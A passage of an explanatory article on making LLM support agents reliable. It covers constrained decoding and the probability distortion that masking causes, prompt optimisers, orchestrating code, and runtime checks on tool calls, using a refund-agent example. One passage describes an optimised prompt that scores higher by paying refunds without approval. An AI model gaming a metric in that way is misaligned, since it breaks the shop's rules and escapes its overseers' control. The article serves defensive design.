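| `none` | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0625 |

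The code samples a token from the last column, the parser moves to its next state, and the cycle repeats. The mask blocks the stop token until the record is complete.

An ordinary parser can't do this job alone, because it would simply reject the half-written record above. The software has to know whether an unfinished text can still become a valid one. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define the set of such texts. If L is the set of valid outputs, its prefix language is

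Lᵖ = {s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L}

The empty text is in Lᵖ, every permitted token keeps the text in Lᵖ, and the stop token is available only when the text is in L itself. Any output that reaches the stop token is therefore valid.

Restricting output to a grammar is harder because tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. The model can produce the value `ask_manager` as one token or as several, split in different ways. A single token can also contain the end of a string, a comma and the start of the next field name. At every step, the software therefore has to run the characters of every token in a vocabulary of many thousands through the parser.

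Most work on speed tries to compute in advance which tokens the grammar allows. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) precomputes which sequences of grammar symbols a single token can form. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that the parser states that accept a given token follow a regular pattern, which a simple automaton can recognise. The software can then look up a stored mask of allowed tokens. With this method, generating Java, Go, Python and JSON was nearly as fast as unconstrained decoding.

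### LMQL and AutoCog

Few developers want to write a grammar for every request. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, introduced LMQL, a query language that combines prompt text, Python code and conditions on the output. The shop might write:

```
argmax
    "Refund request: {REQUEST}\n"
    "Reason: [REASON]\n"
    "Action: [ACTION]"
from "some-model"
where
    len(words(REASON)) < 40 and
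    ACTION in ["none", "look_up", "refund", "ask_manager"]
```

The word `argmax` selects greedy decoding. Braces insert a known value, square brackets mark a hole for the model to fill, and the conditions after `where` apply to the holes. Queries can also contain loops and calls to outside tools.

LMQL evaluates the conditions while the text is being generated, so it must track which results can still change. Its "final" rules label each value as fixed, only able to grow, only able to shrink, or free to change in any way. The number of words in REASON can only grow, so once it reaches 40, the first condition is permanently false. The "follow" rules compute each condition's value after each possible next token. For example, if a hole must contain "Stephen Hawking" and the model has written "Steph", LMQL masks every token that doesn't begin the remaining text, "en Hawking".

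Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prove that these rules never mask a token that could still lead to a valid output. The rules may allow a token that cannot lead to one, and LMQL then has to go back and try another.

In 2022, "Prompting Is Programming" reported that LMQL cut inference cost and latency by 26–80% with the same or slightly better accuracy. The paper counted model calls and billable tokens but didn't measure time. The comparison program couldn't control individual tokens, so it generated text in chunks and then looked for the place where it should have stopped. In a question-answering example with Wikipedia searches, that program used 3,404 billable tokens, while LMQL used 807. These savings are impressive but depend heavily on that baseline and on the interfaces of the time.

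Another example is a word problem about a painter's monthly sales. A condition required the result to be a whole number. The model answered 480, which met the condition, but the correct answer is 1,200.

AutoCog, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compiles whole prompts into automata. In *Cognitive Programming Model for Reliable and Inspectable Automated Decision Making*, Vanderbruggen and Sottile describe its language, in which a developer declares a prompt as a structured document with types and control flow. The compiler turns this document into a graph of steps. Each step inserts known text, has the model choose from a list, or has it complete free text. The software explores several paths through the graph and returns the most probable. At the time of their poster, AutoCog was too slow for production, and they were planning a faster engine in C++.

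### Types as constraints

A grammar can require a function call to have balanced brackets, but it generally can't ensure that the program has declared the variable inside them. This is a serious limit for generated code. Mündler and colleagues found that in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, 94% of compilation errors were failed type checks and only 6% were syntax errors.

The system therefore records the declared names and their types. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. If the model closed the bracket here, the code would be syntactically valid but would not compile. The system searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations, and finds that `num.toString()` produces a string. It then allows `.toString` and blocks the invalid continuations.

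When the researchers checked the types for every token in the vocabulary, every task reached the five-minute time limit. Their system therefore samples one token, checks it, and samples again if it fails. In their measurement with a small model, the first sample passed 99.4% of the time.

Six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, wrote programs for two standard sets of tasks. Type constraints reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other, while perfect syntax constraints would have reduced it by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The type constraints increased typical generation time by 39% and 52%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

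The system covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers applied the constraints in a second attempt at programs that had failed to compile. Some of the improvement may come simply from trying again. Some programs still failed because the model never finished them. In one case, the constraints blocked a call to a nonexistent `.sort`, and the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding calls.

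### What libraries and vendors enforce

Developers rarely implement constrained decoding themselves. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains that Outlines, an open library, compiles a JSON schema into a finite state machine. XGrammar uses a compiled grammar and compact masks. Commercial services offer constrained decoding as a setting. The company .txt, for example, accepts a schema with each request and constrains the reply to it. OpenAI has offered a similar mode since 2024, separate from its older "JSON mode", which is meant to produce valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular set of fields. Developers who use a closed model through a vendor usually have to rely on the vendor's implementation, because they can't apply their own mask at each step.

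Support for schemas varies, and "supported" can mean several things. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers six frameworks, separates three kinds of coverage:

- Declared coverage means that the framework accepts the schema without an error.
- Empirical coverage means that the outputs in the experiments complied with it.
- True coverage means that the constraints permit exactly the records that the schema permits.

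The compliance rate estimates how far a developer can rely on the outputs once a framework has accepted a schema. The shop wants true coverage, but this is hard to establish because a schema usually permits infinitely many records. A framework can fall short by allowing invalid records or by blocking some valid ones. Software faults matter too. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, which presents its own tool, reports that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs.

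### How a mask can change the answer

Even a perfect mask checks only whether a token *can* lead to a valid record, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the model starts the value of the action field with `refund` (probability 0.9) or `ask` (0.1). After `refund`, it would almost always write `_review`, but `refund_review`, which would send the case to a manager, isn't on the shop's list. The only valid continuation is the closing quotation mark, which has probability 0.01. After `ask`, the valid continuation `_manager"` has probability 0.9.

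Both first tokens can lead to a valid value, so the mask leaves them alone. It then forces the only valid continuation.

| Value | Probability without a mask | Share among valid values | Share with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.099 = 9.1% | 90% |
| `ask_manager` | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.099 = 90.9% | 10% |

A rule about form turned most of the agent's requests for review into refunds. With greedy decoding, the agent would choose a refund every time. The problem, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out, is that the masking algorithm commits to a beginning even when most of its likely continuations are errors. Even if the closing quotation mark had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the masked agent would still choose `refund` in 90% of replies.

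The distortion can occur even when the model has no preference among strings. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar permits a string that starts with 0 only if every later digit is also 0. This leaves 17 valid strings, so each should have probability 1/17. Masking produces 00000 half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then forces every later digit to be 0.

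*AdapTrack* (2025) states that a correction should preserve the ratio between the probabilities the model gave to any two valid outputs. For `refund` and `ask_manager`, that ratio is 1 to 10, but masking changes it to 9 to 1. The simplest way to restore it is rejection sampling, in which the model generates without restrictions and the code discards invalid outputs. In the example, the code would discard about nine out of ten attempts, and a long record could require far more attempts.

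The exact correction during generation, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives, weights each token by its prospects:

p*(t | s) = p(t | s) × h(s t) / h(s)

Here h(s) is the probability that the model, continuing freely from text s, ends with a valid output. For `refund` the formula gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099 = 0.091, as it should. But computing h exactly requires summing probabilities over all possible continuations, which is impractical for real models and grammars.

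Researchers therefore estimate it. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues improve the estimate with a growing bank of earlier samples. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that this works only if the samples are representative enough. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) instead estimates it one step ahead, by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar would allow next. It uses the probabilities from the current position to avoid running the model again, so the estimate takes little compute but is rough. The same paper reports that Outlines and XGrammar apply no correction.

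A shop that runs its own model can watch for the problem by logging Z. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion adds up over the steps where Z is small. In the refund example, Z is 1 at the first step and 0.01 at the second, so the log would show that the mask overrode the model at the second step. The shop could then add `refund_review` to its list, or state the permitted values more clearly in the prompt. The paper's remedy is to have the model write an unconstrained draft first and then generate the structured answer with the draft in its context.

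### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Requiring structured output may also weaken a model's reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with formats such as JSON. The structured formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, generally more so when they were stricter, but JSON mode often improved accuracy on classification. Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task that asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so the reasoning came too late to help.

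.txt, which sells this technology, published a rebuttal that November. In *Say What You Mean*, its employee Kurt points out that the two conditions used different prompts, and that one of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON or the required fields. He repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, and accuracy was slightly higher with structure on all of them (0.77 against 0.73 on the last-letter task). An independent replication by Castillo (2024), *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, supports him on this model. Castillo also tested GPT-4o mini on a task about tracking swapped objects. With three examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in free text but 66% with an enforced schema. It scored 70% with JSON from function calling and 63% with JSON mode, so most of the loss probably came from answering in JSON rather than from enforcing the schema.

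Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show in *CRANE* that restricting a model's output can limit which problems it can solve. If a model is asked whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, and the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", it has a single step in which to find the answer. They prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't do this for networks of every size, unless two classes of problems that theorists generally believe to be different are the same. A suitable model can solve the problem if it has room to write out intermediate steps.

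The proof applies to grammars that leave no room for reasoning, so the remedy is to make room for it. *CRANE* alternates between free reasoning and constrained answers, and gained up to 10 percentage points on tests of symbolic reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model reason freely, and applies the constraints once the model produces a trigger token.

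The two most recent studies partly disagree about how enforcing a format affects accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, held the prompt and the expected format fixed and found that masking consistently matched or beat free decoding. On the last-letter task, with identical reasoning beforehand, masking raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a format lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, while asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Because a result for one model may not hold for another, developers should test the model they intend to use with and without enforcement.

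*Constrained Decoding* also proves that masking can't reduce the probability of the correct answer if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits that answer, because masking divides the answer's probability by values of Z that are never above 1. But masking can raise the probability of a wrong answer by much more. In the refund example, suppose the right action is `ask_manager`. The mask raises its probability from 9% to 10%, and raises that of a wrong refund from 0.9% to 90%. Without the mask, most replies would have been invalid, and the shop's software could have rejected them and tried again. A benchmark gives zero for both invalid and wrong answers, but the shop would much rather have an invalid one.

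### What this secures for rule (a)

If the grammar and its implementation are correct, every completed reply is a well-formed record, however long the conversation and whatever the customer types. A length limit can still cut a record off before it is complete, and constraints sometimes contribute to this. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* reports endless repetition under constraints such as JSON schemas, more often in smaller models. The shop could limit the length of its message field, as Kurt's schema limited the reasoning field to 250 characters.

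The other exception is a schema feature that the library or vendor accepts but doesn't enforce, such as a pattern for order numbers. The shop should therefore run an ordinary validator on each finished record before using it. This takes little compute and also catches truncated records. It follows Leroy's arrangement, in which a checker tests the output of an untrusted component. If a record fails, the code can ask the model again or pass the case to a person.

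Restricting the form of the output doesn't make its contents true. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the worrying case for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema", and it can occur in large ones too. Narrower fields can rule out some false values. For example, at the start of each chat, the shop could build a schema whose order field permits only that customer's own order numbers, or no order number. The agent couldn't put another customer's order number in that field, but it could still describe that other customer's parcel in the message field, which accepts any text.

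## Moving order, memory and decisions into ordinary code

A mask controls the form of one reply, but most requests take several steps. To settle a refund, the agent has to find the order, work out the amount, check for an approval, pay, and write back to the customer. In a common design called ReAct, the model chooses each step and when to stop. It generates some reasoning and a tool call, receives the result, and repeats. The agent's findings so far exist only as text in its context. The alternative is an orchestrating program, ordinary code that determines when to call the model, what to give it, and what to do with its answer.

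*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, explains this move by models' strengths and weaknesses. Models are good at combining information in front of them, but less reliable at remembering things for a long time or carrying out a procedure the same way twice. If the code stores the order's details and supplies them when needed, the model can recognise a fact instead of recalling it. Even Cognitive BASIC, the notation that a model interprets by itself, partly depends on ordinary code. Kramer notes that an outside controller must handle any retrieval before the program can resume.

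*Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) describes a typical error. An agent should choose San Francisco if it is warmer than 77°F, otherwise Miami if it is warmer than 82°F, and otherwise New York. San Francisco is at 74°F and Miami at 84°F, so the correct choice is Miami. In a weak run, the agent requests Miami's temperature twice, loses track of the reading, and picks New York in a fluent message. A program that stored the two temperatures in variables and checked them with an `if` statement wouldn't make this mistake.

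### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. For fifty steps, this is 95.1% at p = 0.999 but 60.5% at p = 0.99, so a model that gets 99% of single steps right can still fail about two in five fifty-step tasks.

Independence matters less here than people often suppose. The chance of a perfect run is always

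P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × … × P(step n right | all earlier steps right)

If each of these factors is 0.99, the chance of a perfect fifty-step run is 60.5%, however the steps depend on each other. The assumption of independence matters when a builder measures 0.99 as an average over all steps in all conversations, because errors may cluster. Suppose a tenth of customers write confusing messages, and the model gets 95% of steps right with them and 99.44% right with everyone else. The average is still 99%, but 68.9% of fifty-step runs are perfect. If each conversation went either entirely right or entirely wrong, 99% of runs would be perfect.

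Checks can help more. Let p be the chance that the first attempt at a step is right, c the share of errors that a check catches, and r the chance that a second attempt at a failed step is right. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)cr. Clustered errors can lower r, because whatever caused the first error may also make the second attempt fail.

| Fifty steps | Chance that all are right |
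|---|---|
| Model does all at 0.99, no checks | 60.5% |
| A check catches 90% of errors, and retries are right 99% of the time | 94.7% |
| The same check, but retries are right only half the time | 75.9% |
| Code does 40 steps without error, and the model does ten at 0.99 | 90.4% |

The last row is the main argument for an orchestrating program. The program improves the result without a better model or an added check, because it gives the model fewer chances to go wrong. The calculation counts any error as a failure of the whole task, but an unnecessary look-up does the shop almost no harm. A payment error is more serious because the agent can't get the money back by trying again.

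### Letting software write the prompts

Once code controls the order of the steps, each remaining call to the model has a narrow job. DSPy, a Python library that Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the developer declare that job and leaves the wording of the prompt to software. A declaration is called a signature, and lists the inputs and outputs with their types:

```
class ReadRequest(dspy.Signature):
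    """Find out what the customer wants."""
    message: str = dspy.InputField()
    kind: Literal["refund", "delivery", "other"] = dspy.OutputField()
    amount: float = dspy.OutputField()

read_request = dspy.ChainOfThought(ReadRequest)
```

The last line wraps the signature in a module, which determines how the model produces outputs from inputs. `ChainOfThought` has the model reason before answering, while the simpler `Predict` has it answer directly. Ordinary Python connects the modules, so the shop can put an `if` statement between reading a request and paying it.

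An optimiser then looks for good prompts. The developer supplies example inputs xᵢ, usually with desired results yᵢ, and a metric μ that scores each output. Writing Φ(x; π) for what the program produces from x when its modules use the prompts π, the optimiser tries to maximise

(1/n) Σ μ(yᵢ, Φ(xᵢ; π))

One of the early optimisers runs the program on the examples, keeps the runs that score well, and copies their intermediate steps into the prompts as worked examples. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, revises the instructions instead. A model reads the record of a few runs and comments on what went wrong, then proposes a new instruction for one module. GEPA keeps candidates that each do best on at least some cases, so it can retain a prompt that handles one difficult kind of request even if that prompt's average score is poor.

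This design is the closest one here to a compiler. The signatures and the Python code are the source, and when the shop changes its model, it can keep them and run the optimiser again. But Leroy's proof connects what the compiled program does to what the source permits, whereas an optimiser only looks for prompts with higher scores. Suppose the metric gives one point for each customer whose problem the agent resolves. A prompt that resolves 95 of 100 cases, two of them by paying refunds without approval, scores higher than a prompt that resolves 92 and breaks no rule. The shop could subtract points for a breach, but it would be safer to write rule (b) in the code, where the optimiser can't change it.

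Optimisers also automate what Morris called prompt-hacking, since they try many prompts and report the one that scored best. The shop therefore needs a separate set of test cases that the optimiser never uses.

### How much of the program a prompt may touch

With DSPy, the program copies values into a prompt and copies the answers out, and the model can't alter anything else. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) call this isolated program state and point out that it requires programmers to write a lot of conversion code. Their system, Nightjar, removes the separation by letting a prompt inside a Python function read and write the function's variables, change its data structures, and jump out of its loops.

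Their example is a program that stores a network of papers linked by citations. A user types "Update the graph so paper 5 cites 14". The prompt contains instructions to carry out the user's request, save a response, and leave the loop if the user has finished. The model issues requests that Cheng and colleagues call effects, such as looking up the variable that contains the user's words. Ordinary code called a handler carries out each request and lets the model continue with the result. If the user types "Exit, please", the model issues a request to jump to the end of the loop, and the handler does so without returning to the prompt. Tool calling normally returns control to the model, so this ability to cancel the rest of a prompt is new.

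Cheng and colleagues report that Nightjar programs were at least as accurate as hand-written versions, with gains of 4–19%, and had 39.6% fewer lines on average. They took 0.4 to 4.3 times as long to run as the hand-written versions. On the citation program, with a network of 25 papers and six requests, the Nightjar version had a pass rate of 0.83, compared with 0.33 for the hand-written version, but took 77 seconds to run instead of about 31.

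That accuracy gap exists partly because the hand-written comparison program has the model write out the entire updated network, whereas Nightjar changes a single entry. When rewriting the whole network, the model can easily get one of the unchanged links wrong. A programmer could probably close much of the gap, while keeping the separation, by giving the model a small `add_citation` function.

The shop has a reason to keep it, since a prompt that may write to any variable in scope may also set `approved` to true. Nobody could then understand the payment code without reading every prompt that ran before it. This access makes the code shorter but harder to compose. A handler that blocked changes to certain variables would restore some composability, since every change already has to pass through the handler.

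### Undoing a step

A retry works only if the program can return to the state it was in before the error. The AI company Conjecture built a language partly around this idea, as Leahy and Alfour (2024) explain in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They use "cognitive software" to mean tasks that one could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but can't yet express in ordinary code. They compare current practice to work on the Oracle database, whose engineers reportedly ran millions of tests after every change because nobody understood the whole program. They argue that developers can't even test the parts of a neural network separately.

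Their language, CTAC, is inspired by Ltac, in which users of the proof checker Coq write proof procedures called tactics. Ltac's keyword `try` runs a tactic and, if it fails, restores the proof to its earlier state. In most programming languages, a developer would have to save and restore the whole program's state by hand. Leahy and Alfour also want commands that summarise results from twenty websites by meaning, choose the most relevant tactic for a situation, or inspect what the program has recently done and pause it until a person has looked. A planned keyword, `reflect`, would have the model comment on the program's recent steps, and another, `reify`, would turn a successful series of steps into a new tactic.

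The analogy with proofs is limited because a failed proof attempt leaves no trace outside the computer, whereas `try` can't recall an email or payment the shop has already sent. The program therefore has to finish all its checks before the first action it can't undo. Several of the proposed commands also rely on the model to judge relevance or detect problems. Turning these judgements into keywords fixes where they occur in the program but doesn't make them more reliable.

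Language design is the second of five phases in the roadmap, after basic infrastructure for running such programs. The third is to combine many small tactics into larger systems, as Voyager did. In Voyager, GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs, which later programs could reuse. People could read what the system had learned, but its library gradually went from sensible entries like `craftChest` to less sensible ones like `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. The fourth phase would teach a model facts one at a time and check how it generalises from each. Ideally this would start from an "empty" model that has learned patterns but no facts, which Conjecture couldn't afford to train. The last phase is to build software that solves problems the way people do.

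Some readers objected that this approach could work well for weak systems but make no progress on Conjecture's main worry, the risks of very capable ones. Others doubted that legible systems could keep up, because developers often gain capability by giving up legibility. Leahy replied that the aim is to let builders avoid systems whose behaviour they can't assure, and that the choice to build illegible ones anyway is a matter for governance. This answer is coherent, but it makes the plan depend on political success as well as good engineering. The roadmap calls CTAC an early proof of concept and supports it with examples, so it provides little evidence that a program is more reliable when written in CTAC than in Python.

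### Tests with the model held fixed

Kim's experiment with travel plans provides some measurements. In his design, the Structured Cognitive Loop, the program reads the stored facts and passes them to the model, which proposes an action and cites the facts that justify it. A controller written in code checks the action's preconditions and whether the program has already taken it. If the proposal passes, the program acts and stores the result, and the cycle begins again. A proposal might look like this:

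`{"propose": "book_flight", "args": ["Miami"], "because": ["obs.Miami.temp_f>=77"]}`

Besides the travel task, Kim used two others. In one, the agent may email only recipients in a contact list, and in the other, it may generate an image only if a score is high enough. Every agent used the same model and tools and ran 360 episodes, 120 for each task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Redundant calls per episode | Share of episodes that reused earlier findings correctly |
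|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Cognitive Loop | 86.3% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| ReAct with a document store | 76.8% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| ReAct | 74.1% | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Self-Ask with search | 73.9% | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| ReAct with minimal instructions | 70.5% | 1.12 | 0.68 |

If the episodes were independent, the 9.5-point lead over the best alternative would have a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15 points, but the real uncertainty is larger because the episodes came from only 12 templates per task. On the travel task, success was 80.1% without the external memory and 78.6% without the controller, and removing both brought it close to that of the other agents. When the full loop failed, the model had usually proposed something poor, such as an email that missed a formatting requirement. This is roughly what one would expect if code took over order and memory and left judgement to the model.

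Kim designed the loop, the tasks and the scoring, and the tasks suit the loop well. Each task is essentially a short chain of `if` statements that a programmer could write in full without a language model. The results are more convincing as evidence that prompts handle such chains badly than as evidence about tasks that need interpretation at most steps.

A second paper, *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Kim, 2025), makes the much stronger claim that the loop achieves "zero policy violations". In its method, called soft symbolic control, a standing prompt states policies such as citing evidence for each decision, and code checks each proposal against them. But the main experiment used a small program written to follow the rules in place of the language model, and ran it for four cycles of a weather task. This shows that the code runs, but provides almost no evidence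 of how the design handles a model that breaks rules. The figures for rival systems, such as 3.2 violations per task for ReAct, come from error rates in earlier papers about other tasks.

Kim acknowledges these limits and adds a public demonstration with GPT-4o, which handled more than 150 queries with no detected violations. The controller that enforces the policies also counted the violations, so the count excludes any it failed to recognise.

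This happens in one of the paper's own examples, where a program must divide five jobs among four employees without giving anyone more than 40% of them. The controller rejects a plan that gives Bob two jobs, on the ground that 40% is too much, but then accepts one that gives Dana two. The stated rule allows two jobs, and with five jobs and four people somebody must have at least two, so the controller didn't enforce the policy as written. Similarly, the sample code rejects any decision that cites no evidence but doesn't check whether the evidence supports the decision. An agent could cite the correct order record and still promise a delivery date that isn't in it.

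Kim wants the controller to be "soft", tightening or relaxing its thresholds according to circumstances. That seems fine for a policy against repeated look-ups, but the shop wouldn't want its $100 limit to relax on a busy day.

In *CogniConsole*, Figueiredo and Franceschi (2026) separate the effect of structure from that of the model more directly by using the same model throughout. Their system combines code that coordinates the task with prompts that each have a limited job. They ran 489 probes in a multi-step interactive environment, increasing the structure in stages from none to full scaffolding. Output variation and the failure rate both fell as structure increased. Figueiredo's earlier tutoring study, also preliminary, had similar results.

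Figueiredo and Franceschi conclude that many failures, such as losing track of the context, come from under-specified control rather than insufficient capability. The first part of this claim follows from their design, but the second is harder to defend. They never changed the model, so they can't rule out that a stronger one would have avoided the same failures without scaffolding.

### A vocabulary for the task

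Code around the model can also give it ready-made operations. The article on domain-specific languages argued for this without measurements, which *From Abstraction to Action* (Lisha and Tsarfaty, 2026) provides. It uses HEXAGONS, a benchmark from a game in which one player describes a picture on a board of hexagonal tiles and another tries to recreate it. Players are rewarded for speed as well as accuracy, so they write phrases like "a blue flower" to mean seven particular tiles. The benchmark has 620 descriptions containing 4,177 instructions.

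The models worked in three ways: listing the coloured tiles directly, writing a Python program that produced the list, or writing a Python program using HexaGen, a library of 41 drawing operations that the researchers designed after studying examples by hand. A script compared the resulting board with the correct one, so scoring needed no judge. The F1 score in the table combines the share of painted tiles that were correct with the share of correct tiles that the model painted.

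| Model | Tiles directly | Free Python | Python with HexaGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 0.745 | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | 0.743 | 0.807 | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.556 | 0.587 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.512 |

HexaGen scored best with every model, and the top three scores match or exceed the 0.82 that people reached in the original study. It made no difference for the most literal instructions but led by up to 0.21 for the more abstract ones. Judging by the exact-match scores, the test set probably had only about 62 pictures, so small differences between rows mean little, but the consistent direction of the results is persuasive.

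Lisha and Tsarfaty repeated the comparison on computer-aided design, with two models and a smaller library of eight operations. A vision model compared images of the results in eight comparisons of 885 examples each. It rated the library's version better in seven, and the two versions were practically tied in the eighth. Programs that failed to run counted as losses, and the library reduced such failures, in one case from 51.3% to 35.1%, so some of its advantage comes from fewer failures rather than better designs.

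The models were much worse at inventing such a library. Given the training examples and a few basic drawing commands, they had to find recurring patterns, write functions for them, and document the result. The human-made library beat the best model-made one by 3 to 10 F1 points. Quality also varied widely between attempts. Two libraries that GPT-5.1 wrote under identical conditions scored 0.816 and 0.700, and the second was worse than having no library. The weaker library treated the hexagonal board as a rectangular grid, so seven of its ten functions painted the wrong tiles without raising an error.

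The models could not run their libraries, and a single test drawing would have exposed the rectangular grid. Models that could run and revise their libraries might do considerably better. Until somebody demonstrates that, a team that has a model design its abstraction layer should test each operation separately, because a fault in one operation will affect every program that uses it.

### What fixed steps give up

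Despite these results, much successful software leaves the order of steps to the model. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's Codex CLI, the open-source OpenCode, and Ark, a small research prototype. All three use a plain `while` loop in which the model chooses the next tool at each step. A fixed workflow would be hard to write for programming, since nobody knows in advance which files a fault involves. The comparison is evidence of what builders choose in a field where mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo. A compiler or test suite catches many of them, and developers can restore the earlier version of a file.

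Rigid structures can also exclude legitimate ways of working. *CogInstrument* (2026) describes a planning tool that turns a user's reasoning into a diagram of concepts and links. The model's diagrams tended to drift, repeat themselves and contain circular links, so the model proposes changes and a deterministic compiler enforces the rules, including a ban on circular links. The paper acknowledges that human reasoning is sometimes circular. A person who thinks that stress ruins her sleep and that bad sleep causes her stress can't put both links in the diagram.

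HexaGen helped the strongest model in Lisha and Tsarfaty's table about as much as the weakest, which counts against the related argument that scaffolding loses its value as models improve. Compared with listing tiles directly, HexaGen raised the score of Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning, the strongest model, by 0.108 and that of Gemma, the weakest, by 0.105. The three weakest models did have larger percentage gains (13.3–25.8%) than the three strongest (8.6–14.5%), but these are percentages of each model's own starting score.

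The results for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro can support either side. It scored 0.839 with only the basic drawing commands, and HexaGen raised this by just 0.022, compared with 0.091 for GPT-5.1. But HexaGen also raised the share of pictures that Gemini got exactly right from 48.4% to 59.1%. People still need the library if every tile must be correct, but hardly need it if a good likeness is enough. The shop needs refunds to be exactly right, but has more leeway with the tone of its messages.

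Builders can use different approaches in different parts of a system. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a controller keeps a list of unmet requirements and lets the task advance only on evidence. One of them, Proof-or-Stop, requires the evidence to be fresh and mechanically verifiable. The model can decide how to meet a requirement, but it can't declare the requirement met. If the model fails, the controller can revise the plan, return to an earlier state, hand off the task or stop.

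### The support agent as a program

The shop could write its agent as follows. An M marks each line whose result depends on the model's judgement.

```
 1      customer = log_in()
 2      orders = records.orders_of(customer)
 3      while chat_is_open():
 4          message = next_message()
 5  M       kind = model.classify(message)   # refund, delivery or other
 6          if kind == "other":
 7              hand_to_staff(message); continue
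 8  M       order = model.choose(message, orders)
 9          if kind == "delivery":
10              send(delivery_template(order)); continue
11  M       amount = model.read_amount(message, order)
12          if amount <= 0 or order.refunded + amount > order.paid:
13              hand_to_staff(message); continue
14          if order.refunded + amount > 100 and not use_approval(order, amount):
15              ask_manager(order, amount)
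16              outcome = "waiting for a manager"
17          else:
18              pay_refund(order, amount)
19              outcome = "refund paid"
20  M       send(model.write_reply(message, outcome))
```

Line 14 contains rule (b) with both of the earlier repairs. It counts what the shop has already refunded on the order, and `use_approval` accepts each manager's entry in the records only once. A customer who claims that the manager has already agreed may persuade the model, but the model has no part in line 14. The program also enforces much of rule (c), because the model receives only this customer's orders and can't repeat an address it was never given.

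The program enforces rule (d) less reliably. For delivery questions, line 10 copies the estimated date from the record into a prepared sentence. The model writes freely in line 20, however, so a customer whose refund has gone through could be told that a replacement will arrive on Friday. A second template would prevent this but make the reply stiffer.

If the model gets each of its four lines right 99% of the time, independently, it handles 96% of refund requests without a mistake. Some of the remaining errors will cost money. The model might read "$19" as "$90", and the program would pay $90 if the order was large enough. But no such error can cause a payment above the limit without approval.

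The program also has gaps that an agent with a prompt might have covered by common sense. It pays anyone who asks for $100 or less, because none of the four rules defines when the shop owes a refund. A customer who writes "the kettle is cracked, and where is my toaster?" makes two requests, but line 5 allows only one. The shop can add an eligibility rule and let the model return a list of requests, but it will probably keep finding similar gaps for some time.

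Each addition also creates a new risk. Line 14 protects only the payment that follows it. If a programmer later adds goodwill payments for late parcels and calls `pay_refund` from that new code, the money will go out without passing line 14.

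## Checking actions against rules before they run

The shop can close this gap by moving the check from line 14 to the only path by which money can leave. The agent can then only propose a refund. A separate program compares the proposed tool call with written rules and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Engineers call this runtime enforcement. It works whether ordinary code or the model chooses the steps, so it also suits agents whose work is too varied for twenty fixed lines.

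### When a check amounts to a guarantee

Such a check guarantees that a rule is followed only if every action passes through it, the rule depends only on information the checker has, and the checker is correct. Under these conditions, nobody has to trust the model to follow the rule, just as nobody has to trust Leroy's unproven heuristic for assigning registers.

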